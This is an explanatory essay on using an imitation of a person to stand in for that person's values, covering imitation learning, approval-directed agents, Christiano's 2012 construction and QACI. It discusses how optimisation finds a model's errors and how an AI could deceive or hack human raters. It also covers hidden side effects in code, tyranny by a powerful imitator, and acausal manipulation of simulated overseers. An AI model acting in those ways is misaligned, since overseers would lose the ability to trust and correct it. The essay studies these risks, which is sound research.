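# Using an imitation of a person as a stand-in for that person's values

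## What it means to ask an imitation of a person what that person values

Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, rely on an imitation of a person. Engineers train a system to predict what a particular person would do or say, then use its predictions in place of that person to make decisions, check another system's plans, or choose that other system's goals. Discussions of the idea often don't distinguish these uses, although a mistake by the imitation has different consequences in each.

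People can often judge outcomes without being able to write down the rule behind their judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can tell by looking whether the eggs came out well, but it is much less clear how to turn that judgment into a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A simple formula that comes close will often reward behaviour that its designers did not want. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) write that the user "only has an implicit understanding of the task objective".

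Asking the person every time would avoid this problem, but it takes too much time. Christiano and Leike's team used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and such systems can need thousands of hours of experience. The team therefore asked people to judge only a small sample of the system's behavior. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A separate network learned to predict their choices, and the system learned to behave in ways that raised the predicted score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

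More general systems would need even more evaluations. Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, estimates that useful work by a general AI would involve billions or trillions of evaluations of possible plans, since a single human on an ordinary day already considers several plans a second. No staff of human judges could keep up. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who led the 2017 work, gives the usual remedy in *Reward engineering*, which is to train a model to predict human judgments and use the predictions instead. Byrnes accepts that some learned substitute has to stand in for the person, and asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's.

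### An official and her flood plans

Suppose an official in a river town has decided about four hundred applications over twelve years, for building permits, drainage works and repairs to the old embankment. Engineers train a system on her files. The town now needs a flood defence and has three options. The first is a higher embankment. The second, which is much cheaper, would let the river spill into a meadow upstream and ruin one farm. The third is a set of gates that would keep the town dry by sending the water to the next village. Planning software can produce thousands of variants of each, far more than the official could read.

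The official is the *demonstrator*, the real person whose behaviour or answers the system imitates. The system is the *imitator*, trained to produce what she would do or say in a given situation. A *value query* is a question put to the imitator about what she would want or approve, such as whether she would accept the gates.

*Fidelity* is how close the imitator's answers are to hers, by a stated measure and on a stated set of questions. For example, the imitator might agree with her on 97 of every 100 drainage permits and still be wrong about the gates, because none of the four hundred files required her to decide whether to flood somebody else. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations the imitator learned from and those in which people use it. Amodei, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) list distribution shift among five practical research problems about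 accidents in machine learning.

Distribution shift causes errors when more than one rule fits the training record. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell an old parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training photographs, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had sorted the pictures by brightness. The official's files could be misleading in the same way. If every farmland scheme she refused was also expensive, no one can tell from the files whether she objected to the loss of farmland or to the expense, and the right answer about the cheap meadow depends on which it was.

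The last basic term is *optimisation pressure*, which is another system's search for options that the imitator rates highly. An option can get a high rating because it is good or because the imitator misjudges it, so a hard enough search tends to find the imitator's errors.

### Learning by prediction

An imitator can learn without the official's reasons. The engineers feed it a file with the decision removed, and it outputs a probability for "approved" and one for "refused". They then adjust the system to give the official's actual decision a higher probability, and move on to the next file.

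*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) simulates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by feel and could not write down the probabilities behind her choices. The imitator handed a choice back to her when its leading models of her disagreed. Over twenty runs of 32,768 time steps each, it did so about 487 times on average, which was roughly 4 per cent of requests because most steps had none. No client ever quit. The setting was favourable because the imitator started with about half a million candidate models of the agent, including the true one, and nobody could guarantee that for a real official.

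To say how far an imitator is from its demonstrator, researchers commonly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write *p* for the official's probabilities and *q* for the imitator's. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines the divergence, for a question with a finite list of answers *x*, as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

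To compare a person with her imitator in a given situation, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of her probability to the imitator's for each possible answer, then averages these logarithms, weighted by her probabilities. This average, called the divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. An *exact imitation* would have zero divergence in every situation, including those nobody has tested.

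Now take a version of the gates that floods the next village without warning. The official would never approve it, so her probability of approval is 0. The imitator puts it at 0.01. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{official}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = 0\cdot\ln\frac{0}{0.01} + 1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.01$$

where the first term counts as zero by convention. With the two swapped,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{official}) = 0.01\cdot\ln\frac{0.01}{0} + 0.99\cdot\ln\frac{0.99}{1} = \infty$$

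The infinity is somewhat suspect because it assumes she would never approve such a scheme, without exception. If she would approve one in a million, the second figure falls to about 0.08. The asymmetry remains, because an average weighted by her probabilities gives almost no weight to answers she does not give, such as approving the gates.

Training by prediction controls only the first of these figures. An appendix to *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) gives the derivation. The divergence is the average of ln *p* minus the average of ln *q*, both taken over the official's behaviour. The imitator doesn't affect the first average, and the second, with its sign reversed, is the prediction error that training reduces. So better prediction means a smaller KL(official‖imitator), at least on the kind of file the engineers have. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues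 (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that this is typically the only direction of the divergence one can expect to be small.

*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains the divergence more intuitively, as a measure of how likely the demonstrator's data would be if the model had produced them. That likelihood shrinks by multiplication as the data grow. The official would refuse all of a hundred such schemes. If the imitator refuses each one with probability 0.99, and its answers are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the hundredth power) of refusing them all and a 63 per cent chance of approving at least one.

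### Acting in her place

The simplest way to use an imitator is to let it make the decision. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls such a system a "copycat". It predicts what its user would do in the situation and does that. A copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes without anyone having to list them. In the town, the council's engineers draw up one version each of the embankment, the meadow and the gates, and the town builds whichever the imitator picks.

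Here errors do harm about as often as they occur, because nobody is looking for the cases where the imitator fails. If it gets one case in fifty wrong, about one in fifty of the town's decisions will differ from what the official would have decided.

That estimate holds for a single decision. Over a run of decisions, the imitator helps to create its own next cases. Suppose it picks the embankment, and builders put up houses behind it over the following years. The next file concerns a crowded flood plain, which the official never had to deal with because she would have chosen the meadow. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a result by Ross and Bagnell on how such errors can compound. If a simply trained imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters, the bound on its error over T steps in situations its own decisions lead to is T²ε. Christiano also eventually gives up the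 copycat's guarantee, because he thinks most realistic machines could not match a person exactly in any rich domain.

### Approving or vetoing another system's plans

In the second arrangement, the planning software drafts schemes and the imitator passes or blocks them. The two possible mistakes now have different consequences. A wrong veto loses the town a good scheme, but a wrong approval does harm only if the software has drafted a bad one, so the danger depends on how many plans arrive and where they come from. With three plans from the council's engineers, a 1 per cent chance of passing a disastrous one is perhaps tolerable. With a hundred disastrous drafts, the chance of passing at least one rises to the 63 per cent above.

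Real errors would probably cluster on a particular kind of plan rather than occur independently. That is good for the town if the software seldom drafts that kind. But if the software's makers train it on the imitator's approvals, it will learn to draft almost nothing else, which is very bad for the town.

Byrnes, following Abram Demski, sees an advantage in having the imitation judge plans before they are carried out. A system that maximises the approval it will eventually receive can gain by deceiving the official. If an imitation of the official as she is now rates every plan first, it will also rate any plan to mislead her, and reject it as she would. The drawback, which Byrnes also notes, is that the imitation shares her ignorance, so it is a poor judge of any plan she cannot follow.

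Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes a design that falls between vetoing plans and setting a goal. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The real Hugh rates nothing and need not be present. Christiano argues that the design fails gracefully. If the imagined Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur acts half-heartedly and someone soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide that it is doing so.

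A rating that only identifies the best action doesn't show how bad the others are. Christiano imagines a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapse, and Arthur assumes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives, however bad a collapse would be. The official's "approved" and "refused" also leave out how bad a mistake would be.

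Christiano also concedes that an agent that maximises Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. He proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Arthur never sets out to find such mistakes. He leaves open whether anyone can build an intelligent system that way.

### Defining the goal that another system maximises

In the remaining use, the imitator's answer is itself the target. The software searches for the flood plan the imitator would rate highest, and the town builds it. The backflip experiment had this structure because it maximised the output of a predictor of human judgments. Christiano's 2012 construction has the same structure, since a simulated person's conclusions after very long thought define its goal.

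The imitator's highest overestimate now matters much more than how often it errs. Suppose the software scores a million variants out of 100, and the imitator is within a point or two of the official on all but twenty of them. One of the twenty is a version of the gates that the imitator scores at 99 and the official would score at 5. The imitator is about right on 99.998 per cent of the plans, but the software will still choose the gates unless some plan that deserves its score gets more than 99. If the council had asked the same imitator to pick among three typical plans, the imitator's errors would almost certainly have done no harm.

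Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect overestimates of this kind even from a well-designed imitator. In a novel situation, a careful learner does not know enough to rule out many things the demonstrator would never do, so it has to give them some probability, which a system that is maximising something can exploit. Fresh human judgments help. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training, instead of only at the start, kept their agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This works as long as people can recognise the bad behaviour and correct the predictor before the behaviour does damage. That is easy with a clip of a simulated robot, but a fault in a flood scheme may not show until the river rises.

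### Four conditions

An imitation can stand in for the official's values only to the extent that four conditions hold, and each of the three uses depends on them to a different degree.

1. The imitator's answers must be close to hers on the questions that people and other systems actually put to it, including any that a search has picked out because the imitator rates them highly.
2. The trained system must have no aims of its own, a requirement that Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend as likely to hold by rebutting six arguments, most of them about a subroutine that hijacks the imitator for its own ends.
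3. Her answers must themselves be a sound guide to what she values, which Christiano doubts when the question is what someone would say after thinking for a very long time, since the thinking might change the person's priorities.
4. An imitation bounded by her level of ability must still be able enough for the work, given that Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to believe that pure imitation would generalise beyond the capability of the people it copies.

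## The view that a good imitation is as safe as the person

Almost nobody would wipe out humanity if they had the chance, so a machine that behaves like a person should not do it either. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind defend this argument most directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubts that imitation will work in practice but accepts an important part of the argument.

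### The short argument

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper rebutting six arguments that an imitator could turn dangerous. They first give their own short argument about advanced systems that learn to imitate humans, which runs roughly as follows.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, very few humans would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
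4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that such a system would very likely not take total control, meaning leave everyone defenceless, and then cause or allow extinction. They also place the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a catastrophe. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they consider a safe target, so anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show carefully how training would miss it.

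This form of the argument comes from the preprint. Cohen and Hutter's abstract in *AI Magazine*, which published the paper in November 2025, is worded differently. It lists the same six opposing arguments but omits the short argument and the preprint's claim that advanced imitators would likely not cause extinction.

In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a critic who accepts its conclusion objected that no human has controlled humanity because people have lacked the ability, so we can't infer from this whether they would want to. The critic wrote that we have "zero data" on that question. Another participant replied that a typical person with ten million dollars would not take big risks to turn it into ten trillion, and that a good imitator would share this lack of ambition. The critic, also relying on intuition, would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted the ten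 trillion without other people's broad consent, given a real chance of getting it.

The critic seems right about the first premise, but the argument can work without it. If an imitator somehow gained total power, we couldn't predict from the historical record whether it would give that power up, and it might well rule as a tyrant. It would still probably keep people alive, because the second premise doesn't depend on what anyone has been able to do. The critic is also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want extinction. So the argument is much stronger against extinction than against tyranny.

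An imitator might gain such power because it need not have one person's limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train AI on almost all written text rather than on a single human. Such a system could draw on more knowledge than any one person has and search through options much faster. It could also copy itself, which alone might take it past human ability.

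Another worry is that "very few" is more than none. A second critic in the forum discussion listed groups whose members have called for human extinction or for deaths on a huge scale, and asked what would happen if somebody imitated them. The reply was that such groups will not train the most powerful models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The worry is even smaller for a town that chooses its own demonstrator, since it knows its official and can pick someone else. But the worry is still a reason to care who else is building imitators.

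### Scoring resemblance instead of results

The case for imitation depends heavily on what training rewards. In one of the official's files, she chose a slow embankment repair over a quick one that used untested concrete. If the imitator gave her choice a probability of 0.9, its prediction error on that file is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it shifts probability to the quick repair, leaving her choice at 0.7, the error rises to about 0.36. The error does not depend on how well the quick repair would have worked.

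By contrast, a reinforcement learner rewarded for finishing early would learn to choose the quick repair, and then any quicker one it could find, including repairs that no engineer had thought of and that the official would have hated.

This difference changes the answer to a familiar question used to dismiss AI risk: how could a machine be smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to work out what we want? Cohen and Hutter think the dismissal fails for reinforcement learners, which could know exactly what we want and still choose their actions by reward. It is harder to see how an imitator could be smart enough to take over the world yet unable to tell a human plan from an optimal one. People don't take over the world to make sure they finish a job, and a learner that gets better at predicting people should get better at predicting this.

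On this view, more ability makes an imitator safer because it brings the imitator closer to the person, whereas more ability in a reward maximiser makes any flaw in the reward more dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also argues that imitation has a safety benefit, because the system is only trying to produce outputs that safe humans would produce. However, the score covers only situations in the training record, which doesn't show what the official would do with control of the planet.

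### What an exact imitation would guarantee

Yudkowsky's concession comes from a 2018 exchange with Christiano that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. For most of the exchange, Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's plan to build a very capable system out of many imitations of people. But he accepts that an exact imitation of a human, if someone could build one, would have "exactly the same alignment properties as the human". He would even be more or less happy to hand Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back later.

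The concession follows from what "exact" means. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far, π(*a* | *h*) for the probability that the decision-maker takes action *a*, and μ(*o* | *h*, *a*) for the probability that the world then responds with *o*. The probability of a whole course of events over *T* decisions is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,\mu(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

An exact imitator has the same π as the person for every *h*. If the world responds to both in the same way, the product doesn't change when one replaces the other. Every possible outcome is then as likely with the imitator as with the person, including disasters nobody has thought of, so the engineers never have to define a disaster. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imitator that is still learning, which puts an upper limit on the probability of events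 that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator.

However, the guarantee makes the imitation no safer than the person. If the official would approve a bad scheme when tired, an exact imitation of her would too. If the town runs the imitation at a thousand times her speed, it will face situations she never faced, and one can say at most that it will do what she would have done.

Yudkowsky values exact imitation mainly because it would avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Trainers can often check that an output has some useful property X. They also want to know that the system optimised the output only for X, which is much harder to check.

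His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Trainers can run the program and base its training score on whether it solves the cube and how many steps it takes. But if the program also manipulated the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, it would still get full marks. The trainers could add a test for phone signals, but that would catch only the side effect they had thought of.

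In Christiano's slightly different account of the cause, training optimises only for X but may produce a system that optimises for some Y of its own, and the system's actions then serve both. Either way, a careless team can get its cube solver by training on the score, while a careful team must first solve new basic problems. Yudkowsky guesses that difficulties of this kind would together add about two years to a safe project.

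An exact imitation of a programmer would put hidden side effects in its code exactly as often as she would. If she wouldn't hide a transmitter in a cube solver, her imitation wouldn't either, and no one would have to list the hidden side effects. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he doesn't think such imitation is plausible and intends to deal with hidden side effects by other means.

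Some supporters also hope to make the imitation more capable than the person. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* describes running a faithful simulation of a human faster and faster as hardware improves, until it amounts to a superhuman alignment researcher that people have good reason to trust. The paper leaves open how to let the simulation improve itself safely.

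### Cohen's household

Cohen had proposed something similar in 2019, in more detail. He asked whether enough imitations of people, running much faster than people do, could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In his proposal, the demonstrator is a group of several people living in a house with a computer. The computer shows them text, images and recordings, and they type their answers. They can collaborate, and they take turns so that everyone gets time off. The imitator learns to produce their keystrokes.

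If there were several households, the engineers would combine all the records into one long history and label each entry with the household it came from. The imitator could then learn from every household. To get household 2's answers, the engineers would put that household's label before the question.

In the simplest version, the engineers record the household for long enough, pick the most probable model of it, and freeze that model. In Cohen's fuller version, the imitator never stops learning. It keeps a large set of candidate models of the household, each with a probability. Before every action, it estimates how much watching the real people choose would help it identify the right model. If the estimate is above a threshold, the people choose. Otherwise the imitator acts for them.

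Let *w*ₖ be the probability of candidate *k*, *p*ₖ the candidate's prediction for the next action, and *q* the average of all the predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The expected gain is

$$G=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,q)$$

If all the candidates predict the same thing, *G* is zero and there is no point in asking. Cohen also gets a limit on the imitator's error from this. No term in the sum is negative, so the true candidate's term cannot be larger than the total, and therefore

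$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{true}}\,\|\,q)\le \frac{G}{w_{\text{true}}}$$

If *G* is 0.001 and the imitator gives the true candidate a probability of 5 per cent, the divergence is at most 0.02, which is a close match. If that probability is one in a million, the limit is 1,000, and we learn almost nothing from it. The rule therefore protects people only if the true candidate is among those considered, and only once the imitator gives it a substantial probability.

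Under this arrangement, a fast imitator will do most of the work while the real people are away, so a person who takes over has to read the record to find out what is going on. Cohen suggested that they might have time to read about the last hundred actions. The imitator would be learning to behave like someone who joins a project midway with notes but no memory of it. Cohen thought that most tasks could still be done this way, but he withdrew his suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook.

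Cohen didn't think the imitator had to get the household's values exactly right. One reason was that a small error about a person's values is less dangerous than a small error in a maximiser's goal. If the official's imitator gives farmland slightly too little weight, it will get some permits wrong. A system that maximises flood protection by a formula with no term for farmland might flood every farm in the valley. An imitator would have to be wildly wrong about the person to be indifferent to human life. He added that people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, so a rough copy of a person should do the same.

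Cohen also argued that an imitator would be unlikely to deceive. To know how its values differed from the household's, it would have to contain an accurate model of the household as well as its own different one. The accurate model alone would be simpler and would predict better, so a learner that prefers simple and accurate models should end up with that. The imitator could not detect any errors that remained, so it could hardly scheme to protect them. This argument depends on how learning works in practice, and Cohen made an exception for the possibility that training produces a goal-directed process with aims of its own.

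His remaining reason was that the operators would stay in charge. They could reward the imitations easily and control what they see, and the tasks would be ones that people can do, so only imitations very unlike people would rebel. This is the weakest of the four reasons because of the number of imitations involved. Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion would be enough for his purpose, roughly one to monitor each person on Earth, and thought that a thousand might do. Seven billion imitations would together have a kind of power that no human has ever had, so the first premise of the short argument would help little. Cohen compared the task to keeping order among a vast number of people, which he thought history had shown to be possible. Another participant answered that no known solution is very robust, and that so much power might corrupt the people who held it.

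### How far the conclusion reaches

Not causing human extinction is a very low standard for a town that wants to know what its official values. An imitator could meet that standard and still approve the gates that flood the next village. It could also meet the standard while giving the answers of the official's predecessor, or of almost anyone in the valley, because the short argument relies only on what nearly all people have in common. Cohen has a fair case that a moderate error about someone's values would not be fatal, but such an error could easily change the answer to a value query from no to yes.

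An exact imitation would do better, since it would answer value queries just as the official would. But the guarantee covers only what the imitation itself does. Suppose the planning software searches millions of schemes for the one that her exact imitation would rate highest. The imitation is as honest as she is, but also as easy to fool. In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says he would expect a much smarter system, trained to get high approval ratings from people of modest ability, to hack them, since people "are not secure systems". The X-and-only-X problem also returns, because her approval is now the property that the trainers can check. A cube solver written by her imitation would be as clean as one she wrote herself, but one that a search found because her imitation would approve it may contain a transmitter that she would never have noticed.

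The same distinction limits what the argument implies about existing AI. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents trained to stay close to a purely predictive base model. The short argument applies most naturally to the base model. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents that are trained to be as competent as possible, and to restrict imitators less. A language model that began as an imitator could belong in the first group after enough reinforcement learning.

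## The view that a simulated person can define an AI's goal

A search for the flood plan that an imitator rates highest will tend to find one that the imitator mistakenly rates too highly. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by leaving the trained imitator out of the goal. They define mathematically what a particular person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone really has, and they make that conclusion the AI's goal. The definition has a right answer even if nobody works it out, just as the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of pi has a definite value that nobody has computed.

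The person as the definition represents her is the *simulated person*. The general strategy goes by the name of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a one-line version, in which *w* is a possible world:

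$$U(w)=\text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealized process of reflection}$$

The imitator scored one version of the gates at 99, but the official would have scored it at 5. If the goal is the imitator's output, 99 is the correct score and the planning software has no error to correct. If the goal is the official's own conclusion, 99 is only evidence about the score. Software that detected how unreliable the imitator was on gates would then lower the score, because building that version would fail by the software's own standard.

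This advantage depends on having an AI that really pursues a goal written in mathematics, and nobody knows how to build one. A critic of the newer of the two proposals below called this the most immediate objection. The proposer agreed that the plan needs such an AI but replied that someone also has to work out what goal to give it.

### Christiano's construction

The older proposal comes from Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). According to the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal begins with a mathematical model of a single human brain and a specification of an environment.

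The model has to give the person's output for every possible input. If *i* is what she receives at each step and *o* is what she does, the model is a function *B* that takes every *i* so far and returns her next *o*. Nobody can write such a function by hand, so the definition has to specify it using data about her and a rule for choosing among the models that fit the data, such as a preference for simple ones. The official's four hundred files would be far too little data.

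The environment is a second function, *E*, which takes her outputs and returns what she sees next. It could simulate a quiet room with a computer. Since nobody has to build the room, the computer can be far more powerful than any real machine, and she can have as much time as she likes. Participants in a forum discussion of the proposal imagined the simulated people using their computers to do years of research, enhance themselves, or build a safe AI inside the simulation.

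Her last output then fixes the goal:

$$o_t=B(i_1,\dots,i_t),\qquad i_{t+1}=E(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad U=\mathrm{Read}(o_T)$$

In the forum discussion, participants took Christiano to mean that *U* is a computation with no inputs that returns a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. This differs slightly from Arbital's line, in which *U* is a rule that the AI applies to possible worlds. The AI's behaviour can affect the number only if the computation refers to the AI's world. For example, the simulated official could use her enormous computer to work out what the AI does to the valley, then grade the result. She could also write a definition that makes the AI rebuild itself into a better AI, which might not require her to describe her values.

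One participant found the idea far too roundabout and argued that people should just solve the problem themselves. The participant compared inventing an army of simulated researchers to fixing global warming by first building a city on the moon. The reply was that engineers could write the definition into an AI that starts on weak hardware. The AI would only have to reason about what the simulated people would probably conclude, so nobody would have to build the simulation.

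Such reasoning is often possible. A person can tell that 7 to the millionth power is odd without multiplying it out. Similarly, an AI could be confident that the official would not decide, after a thousand years of thought, that drowning the town was a good idea. It would be much less sure whether she would prefer the meadow or the embankment.

Christiano himself wrote of the proposal, "I don't think it's an adequate solution to the AI control problem". He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously bring about something terrible.

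*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to assuming consequentialism, as the construction does. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends on its outcomes, and the essay suggests that people choose it because it is the easiest view to teach a computer. The official might think that the town must not flood its neighbours without their consent, however good the overall outcome. She could perhaps express this by giving a low value to every history in which the town floods them without consent, but that is an awkward way to state a prohibition.

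### A recorded question and answer

About ten years later, Tamsin Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Leake works on it at Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation in Europe. QACI uses a real event to identify a person, and defines the goal by what that person would have done if one detail of the event had been different. It doesn't need a model of anyone's brain.

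Suppose the official takes part. In the morning, a program generates a large file of random data, which serves as the question, and puts it on her computer. She looks at it, thinks for a day, and sends back a file with her answer in the evening. The rest of the AI does nothing until the answer arrives. It then pursues a goal defined by the answer she would have sent if the morning's file had contained different text.

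The real question is deliberately meaningless. It is a gigabyte of random data that works like a serial number, since it will almost certainly never occur in history except in that file and its copies. One critic objected that a single exchange about random data would reveal very little about how a brain works. Leake replied that the data is there to identify the person, not to teach the AI about her, and that the AI can then study her by any other means, including asking her or scanning her brain. The critic later came to think the scheme was mostly workable.

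*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* compares this with making an AI maximize the amount of diamond in the world. That requires a definition of diamond that stays correct whatever physics turns out to be. On this view, a file that a human wrote is easier to define, because the definition only has to locate some data with the right causal connection to a human. Everything else is left to her, including the difficulty of defining diamond if she wants the AI to maximize it.

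### One query, step by step

The mathematics is in Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. A simplified version needs four symbols. Let *q* be the real question and *q′* any other text of the same length. Let γ be a way of finding the file in the world and replacing it, so that γ(*q*) is the world as it was that morning and γ(*q′*) is the same world with *q′* in the file. Let *A*(*q′*) be the answer that turns up later in the world γ(*q′*). The goal is then

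$$S=\mathrm{Eval}\big(A(q_0)\big)$$

where *q*₀ is a fixed first request, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and Eval reads the answer as a piece of mathematics. If the answer isn't valid mathematics, Eval returns nothing. The result *S* is a function that gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. Scoring actions directly also makes the official's prohibition easier to express, because she can give the gates a low score whatever their outcome.

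On the real morning, the official opened the file and saw noise, but in the query's hypothetical world, γ(*q*₀), she opens it and reads the request, followed by a lot of padding. She knows how the scheme works, so she realizes that this version of the day is hypothetical and spends it listing what matters about the flood plans. She may telephone a hydrologist, since the hypothetical world also contains the rest of the world.

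One day isn't enough. But her answer can be any mathematical expression, including one that contains another query. In the evening she therefore sends back *A*(*q*₁), where *q*₁ is a file containing her notes and a request to continue. The definition then moves to a third version of the same morning, in which she finds the notes. She improves them and passes them on:

$$A(q_0)=\text{“}A(q_1)\text{”},\quad A(q_1)=\text{“}A(q_2)\text{”},\quad\dots,\quad A(q_n)=\text{the scoring function}$$

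Suppose that after many days she scores the meadow with compensation for the farmer at 0.8, the embankment at 0.6, and the gates at 0.1. Those numbers are *S*, and the AI should choose the meadow with compensation. In practice, the AI would have to guess at *S* and choose the action with the highest expected score.

A thousand years of reflection would take about 365,000 queries. The official never remembers the earlier ones, so she can pass on her progress only through the file. Critics described this as a severe bottleneck. But a one-gigabyte file holds about a billion letters, and she could use some of that space for software that helps her next self catch up. Leake also suggested longer intervals, larger groups of people, and branching queries in which fifty versions of the person work on a problem before another version compares their results.

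Long chains have a more serious weakness. A forum critic imagined that in the millionth query the person is hit by a truck while out walking, or spills coffee on the keyboard and sends back nonsense that happens to be valid mathematics. If each day independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a chain of 365,000 days has about a 31 per cent chance of failing somewhere. Leake proposes putting a thousand slightly different versions of each question to the person, then filtering out missing or garbled answers. That should deal with accidents like these, but it would not help much if somebody in the hypothetical world built a dangerous AI that day and it took over the answer channel, because the AI could take over the other versions too. Leake conceded this and could only hope that it would never happen within the interval.

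### What each proposal needs

| | Christiano's construction | QACI |
|---|---|---|
| What people must specify | A model of one person's brain and an artificial environment | A recorded question, a general account of physics, and a rule for finding and replacing data in a world |
| What the AI can influence | Nothing in the simulation, if the simulated people ignore the AI | Nothing in the recorded day, which ends before the AI starts |
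| What someone would compute to get the exact answer | One mind in its environment for a very long time | The world around the person for a day, many times over |

QACI replaces the brain model with a definition that covers whole universes. This definition is easier for engineers to write down but even further from anything a computer could carry out. It also gives the official her ordinary surroundings, including colleagues, maps, trucks and coffee, whereas in Christiano's construction she has only what the designers thought to put in the room.

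### Whether the AI could influence the simulated person

The AI tries to get a high score, and the simulated person decides what earns one. A participant in the 2012 discussion worried that the AI might get that person to choose a goal that is very easy to satisfy. After further thought, the participant considered this problem a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

An AI can influence a person who exists only in a definition if she predicts what it will do. Suppose the simulated official uses her computer to predict the planning software's behavior. She finds that it will wreck the valley unless she gives every plan full marks, so she gives them. Her output now depends on how the software behaves, even though no signal from it can reach her. Software that understood this could behave badly so that she would predict it and give its plans full marks. Decision theorists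 call such influence *acausal* because it works through one party's predictions of the other and needs no causal contact.

Another participant replied that the outer AI can't control people who ignore it, so the simulated people should take no input from it, avoid running copies of it, and just deliver their output. This reverses an old proposal for keeping an AI in a sealed box, since here the people are in the box and have to keep the AI out. The participant argued that the arrangement adds no new kind of danger, because the people would have to avoid running any other unsafe AI as well.

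The reply works as long as the simulated people keep to the rule, but they have a reason to break it, because knowing what the AI will do with a goal would help them choose a good one. Christiano seems to have expected them to let the AI in eventually, once they were capable enough to do so safely. I think the other participant was then right to distinguish between the AI raising its score by improving the world and the AI changing how the simulated people define the score. Only the second is a problem. But if they define the score by examining the AI's world, they have to keep the two apart themselves, because nothing in the mathematics ensures it.

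QACI is better protected against ordinary manipulation because the AI is not yet running during the recorded day, so it can't flatter or threaten the official. Leake makes an exception for acausal influence, which matters most in the versions of QACI that give the simulated person an unlimited calculator, because she could use it to simulate the AI. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule for combining scoring functions, which might reduce the advantage of threats between the functions.

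### Reasoning about a computation that nobody runs

In principle the AI can reason about the definition without running it, but critics of both proposals doubted that this would be enough in practice. One pointed out that if the only way to learn the answer is to run the computation, an AI with a strong incentive to get the answer may take apart the universe for computing power.

A defender of the 2012 construction answered that people can already reason about what the simulated people would conclude, so an AI as clever as people should be able to as well. It might realise, for instance, that it can learn about the definition by watching people or asking them. The defender admitted having doubts about this, since the AI would first have to understand where its definition came from and what kind of world it was in.

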